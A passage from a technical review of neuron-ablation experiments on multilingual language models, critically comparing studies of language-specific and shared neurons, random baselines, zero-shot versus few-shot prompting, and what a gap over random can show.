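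The difference score measures selectivity, so it can be close to zero even when the damage is severe. Without the middle-layer neurons, Vicuna lost 16.6 points in English and 15.3 in the other languages. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on English to solve the task, whatever the language of the question. But in Mistral, the same ablation lowered scores in the other languages by more than twice as much as in English. The random neurons for this test came from the early layers or from all layers, never from the middle layers alone, so the test doesn't directly check how fragile the middle layers are.

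#### Tuning on a test language

Zhao and colleagues chose where the early layers end by testing three boundaries on the Chinese questions in XQuAD. In Vicuna, zeroing the Chinese neurons in the first four layers lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the first six layers and 10.6 for the first eight. They chose eight because it lowered the Chinese score most and the English score least, which is nearly the same as choosing the boundary with the highest difference score. Chinese is also one of the three languages in the result.

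Leaving Chinese out lowers D from 6.9 to just under 5 in Vicuna, and from 6.4 to just over 5 in Mistral, so tuning explains only part of the effect. The jump between six and eight layers is a bigger problem, because in Vicuna the evidence that early layers handle understanding depends mostly on layers 7 and 8, or on disabling those two together with the first six.

Zhao and colleagues don't report how many random sets of neurons they drew. Vicuna's English score with random early neurons zeroed is 57.8 in the German, Chinese and Spanish comparisons, which suggests that they used the same set for all three.

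### Knowledge questions

To test stored knowledge, Zhao and colleagues used X-CSQA, a common-sense test with five answer options, and separately zeroed chosen attention and feed-forward neurons in the middle layers. Zeroing the chosen feed-forward neurons lowered the average non-English score by 2.0 points in Vicuna, from 39.5, and by 2.4 points in Mistral, from 37.5. Zeroing random feed-forward neurons from the same layers lowered it by 0.0 and 0.5 points, respectively, about 2 points less in both models.

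Zhao and colleagues conclude that feed-forward neurons supply knowledge in several languages, and the direction of the effect supports this. But if these particular neurons held most of Vicuna's knowledge in German or French, disabling them would surely lower its score by more than 2 points.

Ablating the attention set lowered accuracy far more, mostly in English. Vicuna lost 24.1 points in English and 9.2 in the other languages, for a D of −14.9. Part of this difference is a floor effect, because guessing gives 20 percent and Vicuna started 37.8 points above that in English but only 19.5 above it in the other languages. Accuracy still fell by a larger share of that margin in English (64 percent against 47).

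These attention neurons are probably not specific to one language. Zeroing the Spanish ones lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 44.3 to 25.0 percent in Spanish and from 57.8 to 20.4 percent in English, about the level of guessing. PLND analyzes one language at a time, so a neuron it selects for Spanish can be just as important for English.

The X-CSQA experiments had no random set drawn only from attention neurons in the same layers. Such a control would have shown whether zeroing almost any attention neurons does this much harm. The closest control mixed attention and feed-forward neurons, and zeroing them lowered Vicuna's English score by 1.8 points. On the MGSM math problems, Zhao and colleagues drew random neurons from attention alone. Zeroing those lowered the English score by 5.2 points for Mistral and 0.4 points for Vicuna.

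### Neurons active in every language

Wang and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model trained to follow instructions. In their main MzsRE test, the made-up fact is in English and the model has to answer in the language of the question. They zeroed each of their types of neurons in turn, along with random sets of several sizes. These are the accuracies for four of the languages, in percent:

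| Neurons zeroed | Share of neurons | English | German | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 96.2 | 55.1 | 30.6 | 33.4 |
| Active in all languages | 8.69% | 11.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Active in some languages | 13.20% | 90.2 | 51.7 | 25.4 | 38.4 |
| Active in one language | 4.87% | 96.1 | 54.4 | 30.4 | 28.5 |
| Random | 5% | 96.1 | 46.9 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| Random | 15% | 94.8 | 47.1 | 0.8 | 11.1 |
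| Random | 25% | 91.5 | 46.8 | 1.1 | 12.1 |
| Random | 75% | 11.1 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 7.1 |

Neurons active in all ten languages were decisive. Neurons active in only one hardly mattered, except perhaps in Chinese, which lost 4.9 points.

The second result is weaker than it looks because the experiment in effect tests far fewer neurons than the 4.87 percent it sets to zero. The set of specific neurons combines those active only in German, those active only in Russian and so on. If the ten languages have equal shares, only about 0.5 percent of the model's neurons are both in this set and active on a German question. The other neurons in the set are already at or below zero, and each contributes little because BLOOMZ has no gates and its activation function never goes far below zero.

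All-shared neurons have the largest average contributions of the four types. Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly each neuron pushes the output towards the correct answer. On English questions, the highest value was 1.85 for all-shared neurons, 0.22 for neurons active in some languages and 0.02 for specific neurons. An unmatched random set is therefore a weak control for all-shared neurons.

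In a second experiment, on XNLI with Llama-2-7B-chat, zeroing the all-shared neurons (22.42 percent) reduced English accuracy from 59.1 to 3.0 percent, while zeroing a random 25 percent left it at 46.1. The random baseline behaves normally here, and the gap is 43 points. But XNLI has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 percent. A model at 3.0 percent has almost certainly stopped giving any of the three, which is the same problem as LLaMA3-8B's zeros on MMLU-ProX.

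### The random baseline on MzsRE

The random-neuron results in the BLOOMZ table are very odd. Zeroing 5 percent of neurons at random left English at 96.1 but lowered Russian from 30.6 to 0.8 and Chinese from 33.4 to 10.1. Zeroing 25 percent instead of 5 changed almost nothing further outside English. Spanish, for example, lost 12.3 points at 5 percent and only 0.4 more at 25 percent.

BLOOMZ's non-English answers may be fragile because the model is given the fact in English and has to translate the answer, so a small disturbance might make it copy the English answer instead. If so, German would lose little, because many names are spelled alike in English and German, and Russian would lose nearly everything. The losses roughly fit this explanation, at 15 percent of the original score for German, 18 for French, 21 for Vietnamese, 70 for Chinese and 97 for Russian.

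It would also explain the plateau, because switching to English can't further lower the performance of a model that already answers in English. Ablation can cause such switches. When Tezuka and Inoue zeroed Type-2 neurons, LLaMA3-8B produced a lot of gibberish but sometimes gave a sensible answer in the wrong language, such as English.

Other ablations did not complete the model's switch to English, which counts against this explanation. Zeroing the neurons active in some languages, 13.2 percent of the total, left Russian at 25.4 and Spanish unchanged, and raised Chinese by 5 points. Unlike this set, a random 5 percent includes one in twenty of the all-shared neurons. For the explanation to hold, losing those neurons would have to complete the switch to English in every language at once without affecting English questions at all. Zeroing the non-activated neurons, 73.2 percent of the total,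 left Chinese at 16.3, above the 10.1 left by zeroing a random 5 percent.

Alternatively, the random runs may have differed from the others in something besides the ablation, such as the prompt, the scoring or the data files. Such a difference would lower the non-English scores by a fixed amount, however many neurons the code zeroed, and might not affect English, where the fact and the question are in the same language. This explanation fits the plateau better. It also fits XNLI, where zeroing a random 5 percent of neurons lowered BLOOMZ's Russian accuracy only from 47.6 to 47.4, although a test with three fixed answers gives the model less opportunity to switch to English.

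A difference between the runs therefore seems a more likely explanation than fragility, though the scores alone can't prove it. Running the random-ablation code with no neurons zeroed would show which explanation is right, because if Russian still scored 0.8, ablation couldn't be the cause.

The gap over the random baseline is uninformative for Russian. For the all-shared neurons, it is 0.8 − 1.9 = −1.1 points, which would imply that they matter less than random ones. In English, where the baseline behaves normally at small sizes, the gap is about 84 points.

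### Neurons tied to a type of fact

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons tied to a relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. They asked whether neurons found in one language also matter in others, as they should if models answer questions in a space common to all languages.

For each of 12 relations, they gave Llama-2-7B English questions and ranked neurons by how well their outputs separated those questions from questions about other relations, as Kojima and colleagues had done for languages. They then zeroed the top 3,000 neurons and tested the model on 50 new questions per relation about different people, companies or places. An answer counted as correct if its first two tokens matched the reference.

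Accuracy in English dropped for most relations. With the same 50 questions in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, it dropped in nearly all of those languages too. One exception was in the 13-billion-parameter version, where zeroing the neurons for the country of a landmark reduced English accuracy to zero but had no such effect in German.

As a control, Liu and colleagues zeroed 3,000 random neurons and averaged the results over ten draws, and the English scores barely changed. Ten draws is more than most of these studies use, but the smallest possible p-value for a single relation is still 1/11, or about 0.09. They report this control only for English. The BLOOMZ scores might suggest that small random ablations can hurt non-English answers. If so, the English baseline can't replace a German or Japanese one.

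Neurons selected for an unrelated relation would be another good control, but Liu and colleagues report that comparison only in English. Ablating up to about 3,000 neurons selected for one relation had little average effect on performance on other relations, and sometimes improved it.

The tests are also small. With 50 questions, a score of 60 percent has a standard error of 7 points, so only large drops in a single language are informative. For languages in which the model did badly, Liu and colleagues reworded the prompt until the model scored above 30 percent on the test questions, except in Chinese and Japanese, where rewording didn't always help. Choosing prompts by their scores on the test questions favors lucky answers, as does selecting MKQA questions that the model answered well.

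#### What counts as one neuron

Liu and colleagues count 835,584 feed-forward neurons in a model that has about 352,000 by the definition used here, because they treat every column of all three feed-forward matrices as a neuron. This counts each unit twice, once for its gate and once for the value the gate multiplies, and also counts each of the 4,096 numbers in a layer's output as a neuron. Zeroing one of those output numbers erases one coordinate of what all the layer's units add to the residual stream, rather than removing a unit.

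This probably isn't the main source of the effect, because choosing only among gate outputs gave similar results. Choosing only among the other factor's outputs had little effect. Since zeroing either factor sets the same activation to zero, the difference must come from which units each ranking selects.

#### Damage that appears only in combination

Across the 12 relations, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 103 questions correctly with the top 1,000 neurons zeroed but not with the top 3,000 zeroed. When Liu and colleagues zeroed only the extra 2,000, the model got just 25 of the 103 wrong. It got the other 78 wrong only when both groups were zeroed, so testing each group separately would have missed this effect. One would expect this result if the neurons can partly replace each other.

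Sensitivity also varied widely between relations. Zeroing 50 neurons cut accuracy on questions about which constellation a star belongs to from 80 to 50 percent, while the model still correctly answered about 20 percent of questions about people's occupations with 50,000 neurons zeroed.

### Later tests of language-specific neurons

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) reports one of the few tests that compare two selection methods with random sets on question answering, again using Llama-2-7B. The CRANE method traces the model's output back through the layers to score each neuron's contribution, then selects neurons whose contribution is unusually concentrated in one language. The random sets contain the same number of neurons as the selected sets, drawn from the same kinds of weight matrix, but Le and Li don't say how large the sets are.

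The multiple-choice tests are MMLU for English, C-Eval for Chinese and Belebele for Vietnamese. The table gives accuracy in percent with the neurons for the tested language zeroed.

| Language | Intact | LAPE set | CRANE set | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.8 | 45.8 | 34.8 | 42.5 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 34.1 | 33.1 | 31.7 |
| Vietnamese | 37.2 | 38.3 | 22.3 | 36.0 |

Zeroing the LAPE neurons hurt performance less than zeroing random ones in all three languages. This is plausible because LAPE excludes neurons that every language uses, while a random set includes some of them. The model also only has to choose a letter, so it may not need the neurons in the last layers that help it write in Vietnamese.

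Ablating the CRANE sets lowered accuracy more than ablating random sets in English and Vietnamese, with gaps of 7.7 and 13.7 points, but less in Chinese. Guessing gives 25 percent on these tests, so the Vietnamese ablation left the model no better than guessing on Belebele.

Zeroing the Vietnamese set wasn't very selective, though, because it also lowered the English score by 10.6 points, almost as much as zeroing the English set did (11.0). Le and Li then zeroed the same Vietnamese set in the chat version of the model, without selecting neurons again. Scores fell by 12.0 points in Vietnamese and only 2.9 in English, which looks much more like a language-specific effect, but they report no random baseline for the chat model.

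#### Newer models

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* obtained its Belebele results for Llama-3.1-8B by replacing neuron activations with averages, so they don't test zero ablation. In the same experiment on SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model from 2025, average accuracy in the target language fell from 45.2 percent by 5.56 points with the new method and 2.46 points with LAPE. Across seven languages, the new method selected 2,254 neurons in total and LAPE selected 3,962. The new method removed 27 percent of SmolLM3-3B's above-chance accuracy in the target language, compared with 22 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

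That study used its random control only for the probability of text, not for question answering. No other language lost more than 2.40 points, which is some evidence against generic damage. But a random set of neurons might also harm a weak language more than a strong one, so comparing losses across languages can't replace testing random sets.

Another approach is to strengthen neurons instead of removing them. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used LAPE to select neurons for 21 languages, then added each neuron's average activation for its language to its existing activation. They tested this on XQuAD in 12 languages with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters). At the largest setting, the number of neurons selected in Mistral-Nemo ranged from 117 for English to 3,554 for Tibetan.

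Across the tasks, most combinations of languages showed no change or a modest gain of at most 10 to 20 percent. Boosting the neurons of the language in question usually helped. That shows the neurons can influence answers, but boosting them may improve answers even when they aren't necessary for answering.

Gurgurov and colleagues did not include a random-neuron baseline, and one result suggests that it would have been useful. Some European languages also improved when they boosted Chinese or Tibetan neurons. They attribute this to the size of those neuron sets and their overlap with other sets. Another possibility is that the boost changed the style of the answers. The passage contains the answer in this test, yet Mistral-Nemo's token F1 before the intervention was only 0.585 in English and 0.276 in Chinese, so shorter answers alone could have raised the scores.

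They also tried removing neurons to see which language the model would fall back on when answering 70 English questions. Setting the neurons to zero didn't have the intended effect. The models began answering in Spanish, French or Russian only when the neurons were set to −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so the models can't produce these gate values on their own. The shift to other languages is therefore weak evidence of what happens when the neurons are merely missing.

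Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, zeroed language and culture neurons in newer models such as Gemma-3-12B but measured only perplexity.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Neurons changed | Questions and languages | Random baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B | Parts of sets of about 0.13% of rows and columns | XQuAD: English and three others; X-CSQA: English and five others | Equal number; draws not reported | Early layers: 7–8 points lost outside English; feed-forward knowledge set: about 2 |
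| Wang and colleagues | BLOOMZ-7B | 4.87–13.20% of feed-forward neurons for the active types | MzsRE: English and eight others | 5–75%, unmatched; suspect outside English | All-shared neurons decisive, specific ones not |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B and 13B | 3,000 feed-forward columns (0.36% in the 7B model) | 12 relations: English and five others | Ten draws, English only | Losses in most languages |
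| Le and Li | Llama-2-7B | Size not reported | MMLU, C-Eval, Belebele: one language each | Equal number, same kinds of matrix | CRANE beats random in two of three languages, LAPE in none |
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* | Llama-3.1-8B, SmolLM3-3B | 2,972 and 2,254 in total, set to averages | Belebele: seven languages | None for answers | About 5 points lost in the target language |
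| Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo | 117–3,554 per language in Mistral-Nemo, boosted | XQuAD: 12 languages | None | Mostly small gains or no change |

The sharpest conflict in the table, between Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, arises partly because they define language-specific neurons differently. A neuron that PLND selects for German may be active in all ten of the languages Wang and colleagues test, and they would then call it all-shared. Most of the neurons they call "specific" are inactive in any given test. So it can be true both that zeroing a PLND set does damage and that zeroing Wang and colleagues' specific neurons does almost none.

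This can't be the whole explanation, because ablating the early-layer sets in Vicuna and Mistral barely harmed performance in English. At least some of those neurons must matter more for German, Chinese or Spanish than for English, even if they aren't exclusive to one language.

The size of the ablated set also affects how the results can be interpreted. As a share of the neurons counted, the all-shared set in BLOOMZ is more than 60 times as large as a full PLND set. Ablating such a large share can stop a model from producing usable answers at all, in which case we can't tell from the score what the neurons did. A small loss after ablating a small set doesn't prove that the set is unimportant, because a model can cope without either of two groups and fail without both, as with the 78 relation questions.

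Belebele, MMLU and C-Eval are multiple-choice tests that the model can answer with a single letter, while the cross-lingual MzsRE test requires it to take a fact from English and write the answer in another script. Neurons that control the output language could therefore be vital on MzsRE but irrelevant on a multiple-choice test, so how important a late-layer LAPE set appears could depend on which test is used.

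LAPE has had mixed results even on multiple-choice questions alone. Replacing the activations of the neurons it selects did less harm than replacing those of random neurons in Llama-2-7B, but lowered the Belebele score by 2.75 points in Llama-3.1-8B. The two experiments also used different languages and replacement values. Nobody has tested random neurons in the second experiment, so it is unclear whether they would lower the score by as much.

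## How zero-shot settings affect the result

In many of these experiments, the model answered questions without first seeing any solved examples. Researchers call this setting "zero-shot", but they also use the term for training a model on a task in one language and testing it in another. The model has to do the task without examples in the first setting and transfer what it learned to another language in the second, so an ablation can lower the score for different reasons.

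### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

A zero-shot prompt contains the question, and perhaps a passage or an instruction, but no solved examples. Tezuka and Inoue used zero-shot prompts for MKQA, and Gurgurov and colleagues used them for all their tests. A few-shot prompt starts with several solved examples, which show the task, the form the answer should take and, if they are in the question's language, which language to answer in. Without these examples, the model has to infer all of this from the question, and an ablation that disturbs any of these inferences can lower the score.

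In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, researchers train a model on a task in one language, usually English, and test it in a language in which it saw no training examples of that task. The model has already learned the task and the form of the answer, so it mainly has to apply them to text in another language. But training in English can also make the model more likely to answer in English. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* that teaching a model to follow instructions in English alone reduced the share of its answers in the right language from 86.2 to 77.8 percent. With training data that was 10 percent multilingual, the share rose to 98.3 percent.

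An experiment can be zero-shot in both senses, because a model trained on English questions may also get no examples in the prompt.

### Answers in the wrong language

Including solved examples in the prompt can make a model answer in the wrong language much less often. Marchisio and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R model and its base version, which was not trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers with every line in the right language.

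| Model | Prompt | Question and answer in the same language | English prompt asking for another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No examples | 86.2 | 1.1 |
| Base | Question-and-answer layout, no examples | 85.3 | 20.9 |
| Base | One example | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Base | Five examples | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Instruction-trained | No examples | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| Instruction-trained | One example | 68.3 | 82.9 |

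The examples probably helped the base model by making the task clear, since without them it often translated a question instead of answering it. It can't have improved by copying the examples' language, because they were in languages other than the one under test. But a single example lowered the instruction-trained model's score by 30 points when the question and answer were in the same language, perhaps because the example was in a different language.

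These figures don't apply directly to MKQA, because Marchisio and colleagues left out questions that a single word or phrase could answer. They did so because language identification software is unreliable on short texts.

An ablation may need to change only one token to change the language of a whole answer. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) located the first wrong-language token in each faulty answer from Llama3-8B, replaced it with the token a multilingual version of the model would have produced, and let the original model continue. This raised the share of answers entirely in the right language from 36.5 to 68.9 percent.

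Such switches seem to happen where the model is unsure what to write next. In 15 Chinese answers from Command R, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities was 1.23 where the model switched to English and 0.36 elsewhere. The sample includes only nine switches, but it suggests that any ablation that makes a model less certain, including a random one, could produce more answers in the wrong language.

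#### Changing the language without changing the knowledge

Nie and colleagues also showed that zero ablation can correct the answer language. They looked for neurons that promoted wrong-language tokens much more in Llama3-8B than in the multilingual version, and zeroed the top 100. Across 14 languages, the average share of lines in the right language rose from 35.7 to 77.8 percent. Accuracy fell only from 46.4 to 44.9 percent on XNLI and from 98.4 to 98.2 percent on a sentiment test. They did not compare these neurons with random ones, but zeroing 100 neurons picked by a simpler criterion left the share of right-language lines unchanged.

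On a test like MKQA, this kind of ablation could raise the Japanese score a lot without adding any knowledge. It could also lower the score by making the model give the right answer in English.

Language and content can change together, though. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, set neurons for the desired language to their median value in that language and scored language and content separately. They scored content by how similar the answer's meaning was to the reference, using a measure that works across languages. On Japanese questions, 84 percent of Llama-3-8B's answers showed no change in language. The content moved closer to the reference in 19 percent of answers and further away in 18 percent. These changes nearly cancel out, so an average score would have hidden them.

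### The same ablation with and without examples

Adding examples to the prompt may restore the format and language of an answer, but it may also change how the model solves the task, and therefore how much it relies on the ablated neurons.

*Induction heads* are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came after it. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports one of the few direct comparisons of zero-shot and few-shot settings. Llama-3-8B answered with 0, 5 or 10 examples while 3 percent of its heads were set to zero. BoolQ contains English yes-or-no questions, and RTE tests whether one sentence follows from another. Losses are in percentage points.

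| Test | Examples | Loss from induction heads | Loss from random heads | Gap over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0 | 2.6 | 5.9 | −3.3 |
| | 5 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| | 10 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| RTE | 0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| | 5 | 7.9 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| | 10 | 10.8 | 1.0 | 9.8 |

The induction heads seem less important than random heads when the prompt has no examples, but much more important when it has ten. This makes sense because examples give these heads something to copy from. Neurons that help a model infer the answer language might instead matter most without examples. The effect also depends on the task. On ETHOS, a hate speech detection test, ablating random heads hurt performance more than ablating induction heads, regardless of the number of examples.

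Other evidence is mixed on whether adding examples to a prompt shifts the computation to different parts of the model. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that instructions and solved examples mostly engage different attention heads. But *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes some heads that both engage. For zero-shot prompts that had failed, copying in these heads' activations from other prompts recovered roughly 10 to 90 percent of task performance, depending on the task. So adding examples probably shifts only part of the computation.

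All three studies are about attention heads. There seems to be no published experiment that zeroes the same feed-forward neurons on multilingual questions with and without examples, and compares both results with those of zeroing random neurons. We therefore don't know whether the gaps on MKQA would shrink if the prompts included examples, or whether LLaMA3-8B would still score zero on MMLU-ProX with a prompt known to include examples.

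#### Similar activation patterns

In their main MzsRE test, Wang and colleagues gave BLOOMZ-7B 0, 2, 4 or 6 examples and counted how many neurons in each layer fell into each of their four types. The share of each type was almost identical in all four conditions, although the answers improved with more examples.

Equal shares with and without examples in the prompt don't mean that the same neurons are active, or that an ablation would have the same effect in both settings. If 10 of a layer's 100 neurons are all-shared without examples and a different 10 are all-shared with them, the share is 10 percent both times. This is a realistic concern because almost no neuron in the study kept its type across all questions.

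The shares also depend only on whether an activation is above zero at the last token of the prompt. An activation could triple, or change at every earlier token, without affecting the shares. Since the answers improved, something inside the model must have changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples might activate a better combination of neurons rather than more of them, but they did not repeat their ablations with examples in the prompt.

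### A preceding translation

Other kinds of context can also change the gap over random. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small 12-layer bilingual GPT-2 models, each on English and one of 15 other languages. They tested grammar rather than question answering, so the models had to give the correct sentence in a pair of English sentences a higher probability. The models saw either the English sentence alone or the English sentence preceded by a translation of the correct sentence into their other language.

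For each condition, Issam and colleagues zeroed the 5 percent of units that responded most reliably to correct sentences and compared the resulting loss with the average loss from zeroing five random sets. They tested feed-forward neurons, attention units and hidden-state units separately. A hidden-state unit is a single number in the residual stream after a layer.

Without the translation, zeroing the selected hidden-state units did almost no more harm than zeroing random ones. With the translation, the loss from zeroing the selected units rose to nearly 5 percent, but the loss from zeroing random units also rose. Zeroing the selected feed-forward and attention units together without the translation caused a loss of about 3 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for random units.

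Issam and colleagues attribute the larger loss with the translation to self-repair, in which later layers make up for damage to earlier ones. The selected units were mostly in the middle layers without the translation and in the last layers with it, where few later layers remain to compensate. This is plausible, but they selected the units again for each condition, so the two ablations removed different sets. The larger loss could come from the translation, the different units or both.

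In the grammar test, the effect of the selected feed-forward neurons hardly changed when the translation was present, whereas attention units became more important. If this also holds for question answering, adding examples to the prompt might change the effect of ablating feed-forward neurons less than the results for attention heads suggest. However, the grammar test doesn't require the model to write anything, so an ablation can't lower the score by disrupting the format or language of an answer.

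### Training in English and testing in other languages

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, give the fullest results for the second meaning of zero-shot. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral Nemo on English question-answering data, then tested them on XQuAD in Vietnamese, Hindi and Chinese. They wanted to improve the answers in these languages, not to test whether the models needed the neurons.

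They selected neurons for each language with LAPE and with their own method, Activation Probability 90p, which ranks neurons by how often their activation exceeds a 90th-percentile threshold. As printed, the formula compares a neuron's activation with that neuron's own 90th percentile in the same language. Nearly every neuron would exceed that about 10 percent of the time, so the threshold presumably comes from a wider distribution. The two methods chose largely different neurons.

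During the test, Mondal and colleagues replaced the activation of each of these neurons with zero, or with the mean or a percentile of its values on Wikipedia text in the target language. The table gives token F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and selection | Language | No change | Zero | 10th percentile | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, LAPE | Vietnamese | 73.5 | 69.2 | 43.2 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
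| | Hindi | 64.1 | 49.9 | 62.8 | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| | Chinese | 77.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 90p | Vietnamese | 73.6 | 73.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 64.9 |
| | Hindi | 64.1 | 62.9 | 58.6 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| | Chinese | 77.5 | 78.5 | 73.6 | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| Mistral Nemo, LAPE | Vietnamese | 74.6 | 45.0 | 41.2 | 76.8 | 75.0 |
| | Hindi | 66.9 | 51.7 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| | Chinese | 74.9 | 53.3 | 68.9 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
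| Mistral Nemo, 90p | Vietnamese | 74.6 | 74.5 | 6.5 | 43.3 | 63.9 |
| | Hindi | 66.9 | 63.8 | 11.9 | 54.4 | 68.9 |
| | Chinese | 74.9 | 76.2 | 17.0 | 77.4 | 59.8 |

No replacement consistently improved the scores, and the paper's title is based on this result. The neurons may still be necessary, since overwriting a necessary neuron with an average value could easily fail to improve them.

#### Whether zeroing does little harm

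Mondal and colleagues also conclude that zeroing the neurons doesn't degrade performance significantly, so zeroing may not be a good way to switch a neuron off. This fits the results for the 90p sets, where zeroing changed F1 by at most 3.1 points, but not those for the LAPE sets. With the LAPE neurons zeroed, Mistral Nemo's F1 fell from 74.6 to 45.0 in Vietnamese, and the average loss over both models and all three languages was 16.5 points. In Hindi, zeroing the LAPE neurons reduced performance far more than setting them to their 10th percentile.

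The conclusion does fit XNLI, where the model only has to choose one of three labels. Zeroing either kind of neuron set lowered XNLI accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The contrast with XQuAD suggests that part of the damage is to how the model delimits or writes an answer.

When Mondal and colleagues set Mistral Nemo's Chinese LAPE neurons to their 90th percentile, exact match fell from 47 to 0 percent, but F1 was still 61.6. Most answers must have overlapped with the reference without matching it exactly, as they would if the model found the right part of the passage but copied too much or too little. Zeroing the same neurons reduced exact match to 14 percent and F1 to 53.3. So training in English doesn't guarantee that the model will keep to the answer format when its neurons are changed.

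Activation statistics give some support to the argument that zero isn't "off" for a neuron. In Llama 3.1, the average 75th percentile is about −0.05 and the average 90th percentile is about 0.16, so zero is an ordinary value for a typical neuron. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* makes the same point about its English neurons. The argument may not hold for LAPE neurons, because LAPE selects neurons whose gates are often positive in the target language.

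The comparison with the 10th percentile is harder to interpret because it's unclear whether Mondal and colleagues replaced the values before or after applying SiLU, the non-linear function. They define a neuron's activation as the function's output, but their 10th percentiles average about −0.7 in Llama 3.1 and −1.0 in Mistral Nemo. SiLU can't produce values that low, so they apparently measured the activations before applying it. If they also made the replacements at that point, the low values were ones the neurons normally take. If they made them afterwards, the model ran with values it could never produce itself, which might explain why Mistral Nemo's F1 fell to 6.5 in Vietnamese. The zeroing results are the same either way, because SiLU turns zero into zero.

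#### No random control for the interventions

Mondal and colleagues used random neurons only in a separate training experiment on XNLI, where training ten random neurons per layer gave about the same accuracy as training language-specific ones. They never replaced the activations of random neurons during a test, so the 29.6-point loss in Vietnamese has no random-neuron baseline.

Zeroing the 90p set in Mistral Nemo shows that some other neurons can be removed while leaving Vietnamese answers intact. But this set isn't an adequate substitute for a random control, because it may differ from the chosen neurons in number, layer and activity.

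### A design that would separate the effects

To isolate the effect of zero-shot prompting, a researcher could run the intact model, the model without the chosen neurons and the model without each of many matched random sets, all with and without solved examples. If G₀ is the gap over random with no examples and Gₖ the gap with k examples, the quantity of interest is

$$G_0 - G_k$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that zeroing the chosen neurons costs 0.20 in token F1 without examples and 0.06 with five, while random neurons cost 0.02 both times. The gap falls from 0.18 to 0.04, so most of it depends on the absence of examples. This total doesn't show why. Separate scores for correctness, format and answer language would help:

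- If many answers are in the wrong language or format without examples but few are with them, the examples probably restored what the ablation had disturbed.
- If language and format are fine in both conditions and only correctness differs, the model probably relies on other neurons when it has examples.

Answers should be scored for correctness regardless of their language. MKQA has reference answers in every language it covers, so a scorer can accept "Iran" as a correct answer to the Japanese question and record the language separately. Names spelled the same in both languages would need a third category, since their language can't be determined. Scoring only the answers in the right language would be simpler but biased, because ablating the chosen neurons and ablating random ones would leave different questions in the comparison.

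Unlike the GPT-2 study, the test should ablate the same chosen neurons with and without examples in the prompt. The random sets should match the chosen neurons' activity in each condition, since examples may change how active a neuron is. Some examples should be in the language of the question and some in another language, to separate the benefit of seeing the format from that of seeing the language.

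Zeroing neurons throughout a few-shot prompt would also damage the model's processing of the examples. Another run could zero them only from the start of the final question onward. If zeroing the chosen neurons did much less harm in that run, they would appear to matter for reading the examples as well as for answering.

The basic design needs twice as many runs as the same experiment without examples in the prompt, and the runs with examples take more compute because their prompts are longer.

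## When a gap over random supports a claim of dependence

Suppose zeroing a set of neurons lowers a model's Japanese score much more than zeroing matched random neurons does. It is tempting to conclude that the model depends on those neurons to answer questions in Japanese. That conclusion needs four premises, and the gap over random supports only the first two:

- Zeroing the chosen neurons lowers the score on questions that played no part in choosing them. If it doesn't, the experiment gives no evidence of dependence, though the model may still use the neurons.
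- Matched random sets rarely do as much damage. If they often do, the loss may be generic damage.
- The model still gives readable answers, but more of them are wrong. If its output breaks down, as LLaMA3-8B's probably did on MMLU-ProX, the score can't show whether the model needs the neurons to find the answer.
- The loss is larger in Japanese than in other languages. If it is the same everywhere, the model needs the neurons, but they have no special connection with Japanese.

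### Needed, sufficient, storing and specific

Even with all four premises, the conclusion covers only what this model needs at inference, on these prompts and without retraining. It doesn't follow that the neurons are sufficient, meaning that the model could answer with little else working, or that they store the knowledge. If Type-1 neurons bring a question into the shared space and later neurons recall the fact, zeroing either group stops the model from answering correctly, but only the later neurons store the fact. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) cites earlier evidence that finding which parts of a model a fact depends on is a poor guide to where to edit that fact.

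A claim that neurons are specific to multilingual question answering needs at least two comparisons. Zeroing them should harm answers in Japanese more than answers in English, and more than other Japanese tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

### Keystone neurons

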